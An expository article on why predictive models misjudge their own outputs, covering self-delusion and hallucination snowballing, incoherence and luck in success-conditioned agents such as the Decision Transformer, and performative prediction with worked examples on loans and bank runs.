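Ortega and colleagues also propose using live games to train a network to treat its past actions as interventions. A program chooses θ and shows it only to the expert. Whenever the model predicts an observation, the program scores the prediction against what happens, which is factual teaching. To act, the model samples from its probabilities for the expert's action, and the game continues with the sampled action. The expert then names the action they would have taken, and the program uses it to score the model's probabilities. This is counterfactual teaching, because the expert's action is never carried out or added to the history.

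In prize-or-frog, the model might open box 1 while the expert names box 2. The model gave box 2 a probability of 1/2, so its loss is −ln ½, or about 0.69. Box 1 then turns out to contain a frog. Over many games, half of the boxes the model opens contain frogs, and the ordinary log loss pushes its forecast of a frog to 1/2. Ortega and colleagues prove that, with a flexible enough network, this kind of training produces the forecasts that intervention requires.

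The method requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and is available at every step to judge the situations the model gets into. Recordings can't replace the expert. If the recorded expert opened box 2 and the model opens box 1, the recording doesn't show what would happen next. Switching to a recording that begins with box 1 doesn't work either, because the prize was in box 1 in that game, so the delusion returns. Adding more recordings doesn't solve the problem. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

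Having an expert correct a learner in the situations the learner reaches is also the older remedy for compounding errors. A learner that already predicted the expert perfectly would gain little from the corrections if compounding errors were the only problem, but it still needs them when the expert acts on information the learner can't see.

The task is even larger for a language model, because any token might come from the user or from the model, so the model would have to learn each token both as an observation and as an action. Three tokens with two possible values each make 8 histories, but 64 if each token can be either an observation or an action. A less demanding alternative is to retrain the model on its own actions and their results. In a small test, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that this removed most of the delusion (*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive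 Models*).

### A guessed name

Douglas and colleagues describe how the same thing could happen in a chat. A user asks about a research paper, and the model, unsure who wrote it, samples the name "Maxwell". That name is part of the text at the next step. In the training corpus, people who named a paper's author had often seen the paper, so the name was good evidence of who wrote it.

Suppose the model gives each of ten candidates a 10% probability of having written the paper, while human writers name the right author 91% of the time and each wrong candidate 1% of the time. If the model conditions on the word "Maxwell", the probability that Maxwell wrote the paper rises from 10% to 91%. The model can then reasonably predict that the text will go on to describe Maxwell's other work. If the model instead treated the word as an intervention, the probability would stay at 10%, and the later text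 could still treat the name as a guess.

The human writer may have known their own intention or the result of a calculation done off the page, rather than a fact about the world. Someone who writes that a number is not prime has usually found a factor first, but a model can write the same sentence before doing any division.

The problem disappears when the context reveals the hidden fact. If the paper's title page is in the prompt, the model has the information the human writer had, and conditioning and intervention give the same forecasts. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many settings. An agent that opens the relevant file or runs a test is much less exposed to the problem than one that answers from memory. But tools may not reveal what a user meant by an ambiguous request, and an agent that guesses can then treat its guess as what the user wanted.

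### Models that build on their own false statements

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reported the first well-known experiment on this, which is now mainly of historical interest. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were given three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, which asked whether a number was prime, whether a US senator with certain attributes had existed, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", were often wrong, and then justified the wrong answer with a false claim. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9,677 was prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745. When each model was shown its own false claims in a new session, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 87%, so many of them did not come from a simple lack of knowledge.

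*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) looked for the same pattern in long factual answers by open models with thinking switched off. Claude checked each claim by searching the web. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, an unsupported claim made the next more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model made fewer false claims overall. Its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time after a supported claim and about 50% of the time after an unsupported one. The smallest model's next claim was unsupported 74% of the time even after a supported claim.

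Neighbouring claims may also be wrong together because they concern the same obscure subject, and looking only at mixed answers does not fully rule this out. Chakrabarti therefore ran each model alongside a stronger one. Where their predictions differed sharply, a program changed the weaker model's next-token probabilities to reduce the spread of the disagreement while keeping its average fixed. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. This is better evidence that errors lead to further errors, but the program used the stronger model's probabilities to decide which tokens to suppress, so it may have passed some of that model's knowledge to the weaker one.

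The model's uncertainty about the next token rose sharply at the start of the first unsupported claim, then halved within one token. Its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. This closely matches self-delusion, because the model became confident again before its text became any more accurate. Its confidence may also have returned because fluent text is often easy to predict once a sentence is under way.

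A more direct test is to hide a model's earlier answer from it. That answer contains no new information about the question, so a model that treated it as an intervention should be equally confident whether the answer was visible or hidden. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to choose between two latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. A second prompt let the model reconsider, often with advice that supposedly came from another model. This prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Without advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden, but 0.21 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it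 was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep an answer they could see.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that visible answers act as "proxies for the underlying evidence that generated them", which is very close to self-delusion. But two of their other experiments fit this explanation less well. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed the answer about as often as when it was hidden. A model that simply confused actions with observations should have given the other model's answer some weight too. In the second experiment, the prompt listed the latitudes of 400 invented cities, so Gemma had all the evidence in front of it, yet its bias toward its own visible answer was about as strong as before. Gemma still answered only 76% of the questions correctly, however, so it may not have found the right entry every time. Kumaran and colleagues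 conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself.

### Rival explanations

The training data may explain much of this consistency. Tsui (*Self-Correction Bench*, 2025) placed the same error in either the model's own turn or the user's message. For 14 open models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower in relative terms when the error was in the model's turn. Tsui attributes the gap to fine-tuning on polished answers that almost never include a correction. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced its gap by 76%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average gap by 89.3%. Models with reasoning training showed little or no gap.

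This explanation partly overlaps with self-delusion. If statements in an assistant's turn are almost never retracted in the training text, a predictor will learn to continue as though they were true. "Wait" often comes just before a retraction, so a predictor will give a retraction more probability after it. But the 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui inserted, so it doesn't measure how often models overlook their own. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Many of the uncaught errors may be due to missing knowledge.

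Other accounts don't refer to hidden information. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to learned associations between pieces of text, which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) attributes the gap that Tsui measured to the way errors spread through a network's attention layers. This spread could be how a model conditions on its own words, so this explanation and the causal diagnosis may be compatible.

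Self-delusion also requires a model to treat its own text like any other text, and post-training changes this. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five post-trained models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model predicted the next token with more certainty when reading its own answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had only been through pretraining, showed no such difference. Post-trained models therefore seem to have the information needed to tell actions from observations. It is less clear whether they use it correctly, because greater certainty about the next word could reflect either misplaced confidence in a fact or a plan for the rest of the answer. G. and Lindsey found some evidence of planning, since post-trained models had largely settled on a topic before writing their first word.

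Self-delusion can only explain what happens after a model's first false statement, and none of these accounts of snowballing explains why the model makes that statement. Chakrabarti cites Kalai and colleagues for an explanation. They argue that even well-calibrated models must sometimes be wrong about rare facts, and that evaluations reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

The evidence that models give their own statements too much weight is fairly strong, at least for small open models and for models from 2025 or earlier. The evidence that hidden information causes this is much weaker. A decisive test would vary what the writers of the training text knew, keep everything else the same, and measure how much a model trusted its own guesses. Douglas and colleagues tested small networks playing simple games, and named full-scale language models as the next step.

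## Why asking a predictor for success does not give the best action

A model that perfectly predicts a mixed group of players will, by default, play like that group. To get better play, developers can condition the model on success by telling it that the game ended well and asking which move came next. This usually improves on plain imitation, but it often misses the best move, even when the model predicts perfectly and the players had no hidden information. The prediction is based on average players making the later moves, and it counts lucky successes in a move's favor.

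### Asking for a good result

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known system of this kind, a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on recorded play. Each recording included the situations, the actions and the return, which is the total reward still to come. To use the model as an agent, an operator enters a high return and the model predicts the action that would go with it. A program carries out the action, subtracts the resulting reward from the target return and runs the model again. On Atari games and other standard tasks, the method equalled or beat the leading alternatives of its kind, and Chen and colleagues wrote that it "simply outputs the optimal actions". According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a much smaller and simpler network with the same kind of target did about as well on most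 simulated movement tasks, so conditioning on a target probably mattered more than using a transformer.

An operator can also condition the model on who is playing. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a chess model that receives both players' ratings before the moves, from 500 for a beginner to 3,000 for a top professional. A prompt such as "You are a world-class physics expert" does something similar in words, since text that follows a real expert's name is more likely to be correct.

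When the condition is success, Bayes' rule gives the probability of an action a in a situation s:

P(a | s, success) = P(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s).

When asked for success, the model multiplies each action's ordinary probability by the success rate after that action, divided by the average success rate. Russo (2026) points out in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that fine-tuning a language model only on its successful answers, a common step in post-training, targets the same probabilities. The weak point is the factor P(success | s, a), because it describes how often the people in the data went on to succeed after that action.

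### The three-cards game

Douglas and colleagues use a game to illustrate the problem. A player lays down three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds pay 1. If the first card is a heart, the game pays 1 half the time, whatever the other two cards are. Any other sequence pays nothing. The best plan is to play three diamonds.

Suppose the training data come from players who choose every card at random. On average, 400 of every 800 games open with a heart, and 200 of those win. The other 400 open with a diamond, and 100 of those win by playing two more diamonds. So 100 of the 300 winning games open with a diamond, and a perfect predictor conditioned on success plays a diamond first with probability 1/3. The formula gives the same answer, ½ × ¼ ÷ ⅜ = ⅓.

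If the model opens with a diamond, it always wins. Only one continuation wins, so conditioning on success gives the second and third diamonds a probability of 1. But the forecast for a diamond opening is only 1/4, which is a random player's chance of winning from there. The model wins 2/3 of its games, against 3/8 for the random players, yet it chooses the best opening less often than they do.

Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.) *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) describes it as a mismatch in who is assumed to make the later moves. Conditioning on success finds the action that goes with success when the players in the data make those moves, but an agent needs the action that goes with success when it makes them itself. An agent that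 chooses actions by conditioning will therefore be too cautious, avoiding plans that need several good moves in a row.

Better players in the data reduce the problem. If a tenth of the players were experts who always laid down three diamonds and the rest played at random, the conditioned model would open with a diamond 49% of the time. If the recordings also reliably labeled the experts, conditioning on that label would raise the figure to 100%. Asking for a skilled player can work better than asking for a good result, but only if the data contain such players and the model can distinguish them from the rest.

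### Retraining on its own successes

The other remedy is to let the conditioned model play and retrain it on the games it wins. The new data no longer contain players who open with a diamond and then waste it. A diamond opening now always wins and a heart opening wins half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds that the model opens with a diamond.

| Policy | Probability of opening with a diamond | Chance of winning |
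|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model conditioned on success | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| After four | 8/9 | 17/18 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy under certain assumptions. The game must have a fixed start, a limited number of steps, and finitely many situations and actions. The reward must be all or nothing, arrive at the end, and depend only on the last situation and action. The first policy must give every action some probability in every situation. They also assume that in each round of retraining, the model has unlimited games to learn from and fits them perfectly.

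The last two assumptions are hard to meet in practice. In a version with twenty cards, where twenty diamonds win for certain, the first conditioned agent would open with a diamond about once in 262,000 games. Each round of retraining would still double the odds of that opening, so its probability would reach 1/2 after eighteen rounds. But if each round used only 10,000 games, the first batch would probably contain no diamond openings, and the model would be retrained only on games that opened with a heart.

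Convergence can also be slow when the actions differ little. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. If the data contain both equally often, conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. It would take about 230 rounds to choose the better option 99% of the time. Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. When it fails, it hardly changes the policy, which a developer can detect by comparing the model's probabilities before and after conditioning.

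Conditioning can give the same improvement without retraining. Karwowski and Douglas prove that, where each action has a fixed consequence, repeated retraining is equivalent to conditioning once on a stricter standard. In the three-cards game, a predictor asked for a sequence of cards that would pay twice in a row opens with a diamond with probability 1/2. Asking for three payments in a row raises this to 2/3. Generating many attempts and keeping the best approximates this method in practice, and moves the computation from training to use.

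Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on tic-tac-toe. They trained a small Decision Transformer, with 2.68 million parameters, on all 255,168 possible games and had it play a random opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Moving first, the model averaged 0.57 without conditioning and 0.71 when conditioned on victory. Two rounds of retraining on 10,000 of its own games raised the conditioned score to 0.82 and then 0.83. The score when moving second also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68, although the model had moved first in all the retraining games.

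These gains fit the theory but don't establish it. Measured incoherence fell after the first round and rose after the second. That is consistent with the theory, which predicts that incoherence disappears only in the limit. The original data listed every possible game once, so retraining may have helped partly by showing the model how often a random opponent makes each move.

A second experiment tested self-delusion with a padlock that opens when a player sets 15 switches to match a code. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game and five varied. The model was trained on recordings of experts who knew the whole code, but it could learn only the fixed part. After flipping the last switches, it was far too confident that the lock would open. Douglas and colleagues measured the gap between its probabilities and the correct ones, where 0 means no delusion. Retraining the model on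 its own attempts, with failures labeled, reduced the gap from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, while a model trained only on random attempts succeeded 0.05% of the time. Most of the skill came from the experts' recordings, and the model's own attempts mainly corrected its confidence.

Karwowski and Douglas later studied 140 small random environments, each with at most 122 situations. Conditioning tended to produce more incoherence in environments where the best action for someone who will play randomly afterwards often differs from the best action overall. The correlation was moderate, at 0.395.

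### When the success was luck

The second problem can arise even with a single move. Suppose a safe option always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3. The recorded players chose each option half the time and averaged 4. If an operator asks the predictor for a return of 10, it always chooses the gamble, because the safe option never paid 10, and the average falls to 3. Asking for exactly 5 would give the safe option every time, but the operator would have to know to ask for 5. Asking for at least 5 gives the safe option 77% of the time and an average of 4.54.

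Retraining does not help an operator who asks for a return of 10, because the agent already gambles every time and the gamble is the best way to get 10. Russo's guarantee also holds here, since conditioning doubled the chance of a return of 10, from 15% to 30%. Conditioning lowered the average return because the action most likely to give an exceptional return need not have the highest average. Russo warns that counting only returns above a threshold as successes can speed up improvement but direct it at the wrong objective.

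*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that even a realistic target can fail. In its example, one option always returns 1, while a gamble sometimes returns 1 but averages −2.5. A model conditioned on a return of 1 gambles in a third of its games and averages −0.17, although it could have got 1 every time. The recorded games that meet the target exclude every game in which the gamble lost, so the model learns from data in which the gamble always returns 1.

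Paster and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, an agent can reliably reach a target only if meeting it reveals nothing about the environment's behaviour beyond what the earlier situations and actions reveal. A high return usually fails this test because it is evidence of good luck. Their method, ESPER, sorts the recordings into groups so that a recording's group gives no information about chance events. It then replaces each recorded return with the average for its group, and the operator asks for a high average.

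On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, this raised the best win rate from 57% to 81%. On the gambling task, a Decision Transformer averaged about zero at best, while ESPER reached the maximum of 1. However, ESPER depends on learning a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its training is sensitive to settings.

The problem went unnoticed for some time because most of the standard tests involve little chance. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) gives this observation a mathematical basis. It studies methods that repeatedly retrain an agent on recordings labelled with the results they reached, and it treats the Decision Transformer as a single round of such a method. These methods come close to optimal behaviour if the environment is close enough to deterministic. In other environments, a tiny change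 in the probabilities can make the agent's success rate change abruptly.

### What more data and larger models can fix

More recordings or a larger network will correct an inaccurate forecast, such as a wrong estimate of how often a heart opening wins. They will not remove incoherence or the effect of luck, because both affect even a predictor that is perfect on its data. Paster and colleagues tested this for luck in the game 2048. Increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million frames did not improve the return-conditioned agent, while ESPER got closer to its targets.

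Adding more of the same data can't solve this problem, but different data can help. Retraining on games the agent has played supplies examples in which it makes its own later moves. If the recorded players are consistently good, predictions no longer need to be pessimistic about later moves. A larger model might also get better at recognising a skilled player from the context, which would make conditioning on skill more effective, though it would still need evidence of skill in the prompt and examples of skilled play in the data.

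Recordings of failures also help distinguish good choices from lucky ones, because they include the gambles that lost. *Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, 2026) analyses a training method that imitates successful answers and penalises the model unless it makes them clearly more probable than failed ones. If each complete answer counts as a single choice and the settings are strong enough, this method does at least as well as imitating successes alone, and strictly better when some of the answers that can succeed do so more often than others. The guarantee does not extend to tasks with several steps, and Sarangi and Sinha construct one in which imitating successes alone does better at every setting.

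### Evidence from language models

When a model writes plain text, each token it chooses is simply added to the text, so no luck is involved between one token and the next. Luck enters when an agent calls tools that may fail, deals with other people or has an unreliable grader. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) studies its effect on reinforcement learning for a model with 2 billion parameters that handled customer requests in a simulated back office. Such training compares attempts at the same task, so an attempt can look worse than the others merely because its tools failed. When every attempt at a task faced the same pattern of faults, the trained model's final success rate was 5.1 percentage points higher on average, although the change did not meet the target for faster learning that Sakib had set in advance. Unreliable grading also distorts the comparison. If a grader wrongly fails one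 correct attempt in ten, a group of eight correct attempts will receive differing grades 57% of the time, and training will then penalise correct behaviour.

Luck can also mislead a model that is not retrained but only reads about past results. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 current models on 256 invented tasks, each with a reliable tool and a less reliable one. A model read an account of one earlier run and wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then saw the lesson and the full record of hundreds of runs, and chose a tool. When the reliable tool had failed by chance in that earlier run, models given the lesson chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

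The models abandoned a good choice after bad luck, but a lucky success of the worse tool had almost no effect. This is the opposite of a Decision Transformer's error. The effect of bad luck was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, a model could reasonably suspect that the tool was currently faulty. The effect was clear in six of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, and small or absent in the Claude and GPT models. A revised instruction that allowed the lesson to be that nothing needed to change reduced the rate from 11.6% to 3.1%.

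In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found that assigning a model an expert role did not reliably improve its accuracy on difficult academic questions, while roles such as a layperson or a toddler often reduced it. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), expert roles generally did better than random ones, but for a model trained to reason they did more harm. However, *Principled Personas* (2025) describes a common, often unstated belief that expert roles make models more competent, and guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages users to assign roles, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*.

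The pattern is consistent with conditioning on skill. A model can still imitate a weaker writer on request, but the word "expert" adds little if post-training has already taught the model to answer as well as it can. Lennart Meincke, one of Basil's co-authors, told Knowledge at Wharton that people expected such roles to help a lot when language models first appeared, but "it matters less today".

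None of these experiments measures incoherence, which concerns a model's expectations about its own later moves. Douglas and colleagues suggest that incoherence may be one reason language models have needed careful prompts. Karwowski and Douglas propose training a sequence model on a game such as chess with a controlled set of players. Researchers could then calculate the best move for an agent that will keep playing like those players and the best move for one that will keep playing as itself, and see which the model chooses.

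## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

So far, the models have affected the world through the actions they took. A forecast can also affect the world, even when nobody treats it as an action, because people read it and respond. If a newspaper forecasts that a bank will fail, its readers may withdraw their money. The proof that honest forecasts earn the best expected score assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

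### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gave the effect its name and illustrated it with a fictional bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is solvent, but a false rumour spreads that it is not. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and within two days the bank fails. The depositors' belief caused the failure, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. Merton warned that people who make such a prophecy can later cite the outcome as proof that they were right from the start.

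Merton called the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy a suicidal prophecy, a forecast that changes people's behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. For instance, a navigation service that forecasts light traffic on a road may attract enough drivers to cause a jam. Researchers now call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the term to the philosophy of language, where a performative sentence, such as an apology or a promise, carries out an act instead of describing one.

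### When an accurate public forecast exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics could never produce valid economic forecasts, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy it described. Opinion polls may likewise affect elections. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* sets out two hypotheses: a bandwagon effect, in which a party gaining in the polls attracts more voters, and an underdog effect, in which a losing party attracts sympathy votes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount the 1954 replies to Morgenstern by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections. All three concluded that a forecast can, in principle, allow for its own effect and still come true.

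Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which do not affect events, from public ones, which may. In these terms, a model's forecasts are private during pretraining and become public once a person or a program acts on them.

If the outcome changes continuously with the published forecast, at least one forecast will come true when published. Let p be the forecast and f(p) the outcome that follows, both between 0 and 1. Plot f(p) against p in a square, and draw the diagonal where the two are equal. The curve of f runs unbroken from the left edge to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere. At that point f(p) = p, so the forecast comes true, and p is called a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem gives the same conclusion for events with more than two possible outcomes.

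This argument requires f to be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. Suppose that drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or more, and all use it otherwise. A forecast of 50% or more then guarantees a clear road and a lower one guarantees a jam, so no forecast is accurate. A large crowd may respond more smoothly, since people differ in how much risk they accept. But a program that acts whenever a probability passes a threshold responds with the same kind of jump, and an agent's scaffold can easily contain such a rule.

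The 1954 results also left open how a forecaster could find the fixed point without knowing f. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can learn to make accurate forecasts from experience, even when f is not continuous, by choosing them partly at random. In the traffic example, the service could toss a coin each day and announce 49.9% after heads and 50% after tails. Jams would then occur on half the days, and the forecasts would average just under 50%. The service would look accurate to anyone who treats 49.9% and 50% as the same forecast, but drivers would learn nothing useful from it. A test that separated the two numbers would show that one is always too low and the other always too high. Perdomo's guarantee holds only for a given collection of such tests. For a fixed collection, the error from limited data shrinks with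 the square root of the number of observations, which is the usual rate when forecasts have no effect.

### A model that changes its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning, where one set of parameters produces forecasts for many people. In the paper, θ denotes the parameters, and a function D, called the distribution map, gives the distribution of data D(θ) that results from deploying the model. In causal notation, D(θ) is the distribution under do(θ). During pretraining, D(θ) is the same for every θ.

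The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here Z is a data point and ℓ is the loss. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the forecasts and the data used to evaluate them. A model can therefore be good in two senses. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first model brings about. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model is evaluated on the data it brings about itself.

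An example from the paper shows how the two differ. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) retells it as a story about loans. Applicants have either a good record (X = 1) or a bad one (X = −1). The lender forecasts a repayment chance of ½ + θX, and the true chance is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ measures how much the record matters by itself, and ε measures how much the forecast matters, perhaps because a good forecast brings a lower interest rate. The table uses μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2.

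| Model | θ | Forecast for a good record | True chance after deployment | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best before deployment | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model is accurate, while the optimal model exaggerates but has a lower loss, because its exaggeration pushes repayment further from 50% and so makes outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish learning, which lowers the loss on the existing data, from steering, which changes the data so that the loss is lower. Choosing a forecaster only for its score would reward steering.

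Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a developer only has to collect data after deployment and see whether training on that data returns the same model. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would need to know how the world would respond to every other model.

All of this assumes that people respond to the same model that makes the decisions. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study institutions that show people one model and use another. In the loan example, the lender could publish forecasts of 100% and 0%, which would move the true chances to 80% and 20%, and privately use the true chances to make its decisions. Its average loss would fall to 0.16, lower than it could achieve by publishing the model it uses.

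### When retraining settles down

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Each round, they collect data generated under the last model and fit a new one to it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model under conditions on the loss and on how the data distribution depends on the deployed model.

The loss must be strongly convex with constant γ, which means that it curves upwards at least that sharply as the parameters move away from their best value. It must also be smooth with constant β, so that its slope never changes more than β times as fast as the parameters or the data do. Finally, the distribution map must be ε-sensitive. Moving the parameters by some distance may move the data distribution by at most ε times that distance. (The distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability has to travel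 to turn one into the other. For a single yes-or-no event, it is the difference between the two probabilities.) Retraining converges if

ε < γ/β,

and each round then multiplies the distance from the stable model by εβ/γ or less.

For example, suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening when the published forecast is 0, and every ten points added to the forecast raise that chance by 2.5 points. Then f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p. For the squared loss, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that ε is less than 1, and here ε is 0.25. In each round, the best new forecast is the frequency that followed the previous forecast. A forecaster who starts at 0 sees the event happen 30% of the time and publishes 0.3. Over the next three rounds, the frequency rises to 0.375, 0.394 and 0.398. Solving p = 0.3 + 0.25p gives a fixed point of 0.4. The forecast's distance from the fixed point shrinks to a quarter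 of its previous value each round, from 0.4 to 0.1, 0.025 and 0.006.

The log loss produces the same sequence because it also rewards reporting the observed frequency. The theorem doesn't cover the log loss, whose slope changes without limit as a forecast approaches 0 or 1. The theorem's condition is enough for convergence, but retraining can also converge without it.

Retraining can fail to reach an accurate forecast even when one exists. If f(p) = 1 − p, the sensitivity is exactly 1 and the forecast 0.5 is a fixed point, but a forecaster who starts at 0.2 moves to 0.8, then back to 0.2, and keeps alternating. Moving only halfway towards the observed frequency would solve the problem in this case, because the forecast would go from 0.2 to 0.5 and stay there. In the traffic example, where a jam follows any forecast below 50%, retraining alternates between 0 and 1.

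Perdomo and colleagues show that none of the conditions can simply be dropped. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can jump between two extremes at any sensitivity above zero. This matters for large neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their parameters. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues cite later work that relaxes the conditions enough to study neural networks. They also cite a result by Kabra and Patel that retraining can fail to converge, or settle far from the optimum, under simple and realistic responses, especially when data are limited.

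When the original conditions do hold, a stable model and an optimal one are close together if the model's influence on the data, ε, is weak. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. When ε is zero, the two models are the same, as in ordinary training.

### Two self-confirming forecasts for the same bank

Stronger influence can create several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run. If p is the forecast, the chance of a run is

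f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The second term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three forecasts are accurate when published. To see which one retraining leads to, suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and replaces its forecast each round with the frequency of runs in the previous round.

| Round | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.6 | Starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.6 | 0.718 |
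| 2 | 0.446 | 0.6 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.6 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.6 | 0.880 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Forecasts that start below 0.6 move toward 0.1, and those that start above it move toward 0.9. Between 0.1 and 0.6, runs happen slightly less often than forecast, so each correction lowers the forecast and reassures more depositors. Between 0.6 and 0.9, runs happen slightly more often than forecast, so each correction raises the forecast and alarms more depositors. The slope of f at 0.6 is 1.225, so a small distance from that forecast grows by 22.5% each round. The slopes at 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.4 and 0.64, so small distances from those forecasts shrink. A newspaper that started at exactly 0.6 would stay there only until chance moved the observed frequency slightly away from 0.6.

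The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average squared loss, 0.09, so the newspaper's accuracy record would not favour either, although runs are nine times as common under the second. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that result from using such a model never count against it. Oesterheld and colleagues see a possible safety advantage in the forecast's dependence on the starting point, because a system that reaches a forecast by historical accident has not selected it in pursuit of a goal. Depositors may still end up with the forecast that leads to more runs.

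The forecast 0.6 is as accurate as the others, but its loss is 0.24 because a run that happens 60% of the time is hard to predict. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can match the true probabilities perfectly and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, even when a different forecast would have made those outcomes much easier to predict. Matching the true probabilities is therefore a weaker achievement when the forecaster helps to set them.

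The example also assumes that the public has no memory, so a forecast of 0.2 has the same effect whether or not the newspaper published 0.9 the week before. Real depositors might stay nervous, and an improved forecast can't reopen a failed bank. Later versions of the theory let the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the model.

### Effects that experiments have demonstrated

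A good track record doesn't show whether forecasts caused the outcomes they predicted. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. When a teacher expects a pupil to do well and the pupil does, the teacher's expectation may have caused the success, or the teacher may have recognised the pupil's talent. This is again the difference between conditioning on a belief and intervening on it. The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers set the belief themselves.

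In a school experiment that Rosenthal and Jacobson published in 1968, researchers chose a small proportion of pupils at random and convinced their teachers that these pupils had especially high potential. At the end of the year, the researchers compared the chosen pupils with the others. Because the choice was random, any difference in performance measured the effect of the teachers' expectations. The design is hard to repeat because teachers who have heard of it may be suspicious if psychologists give them a list of talented pupils. Other researchers have used records from schools in Michigan to test whether teachers' expectations predict later performance after controlling for earlier performance and many other factors. Biggs finds their case for a causal effect convincing.

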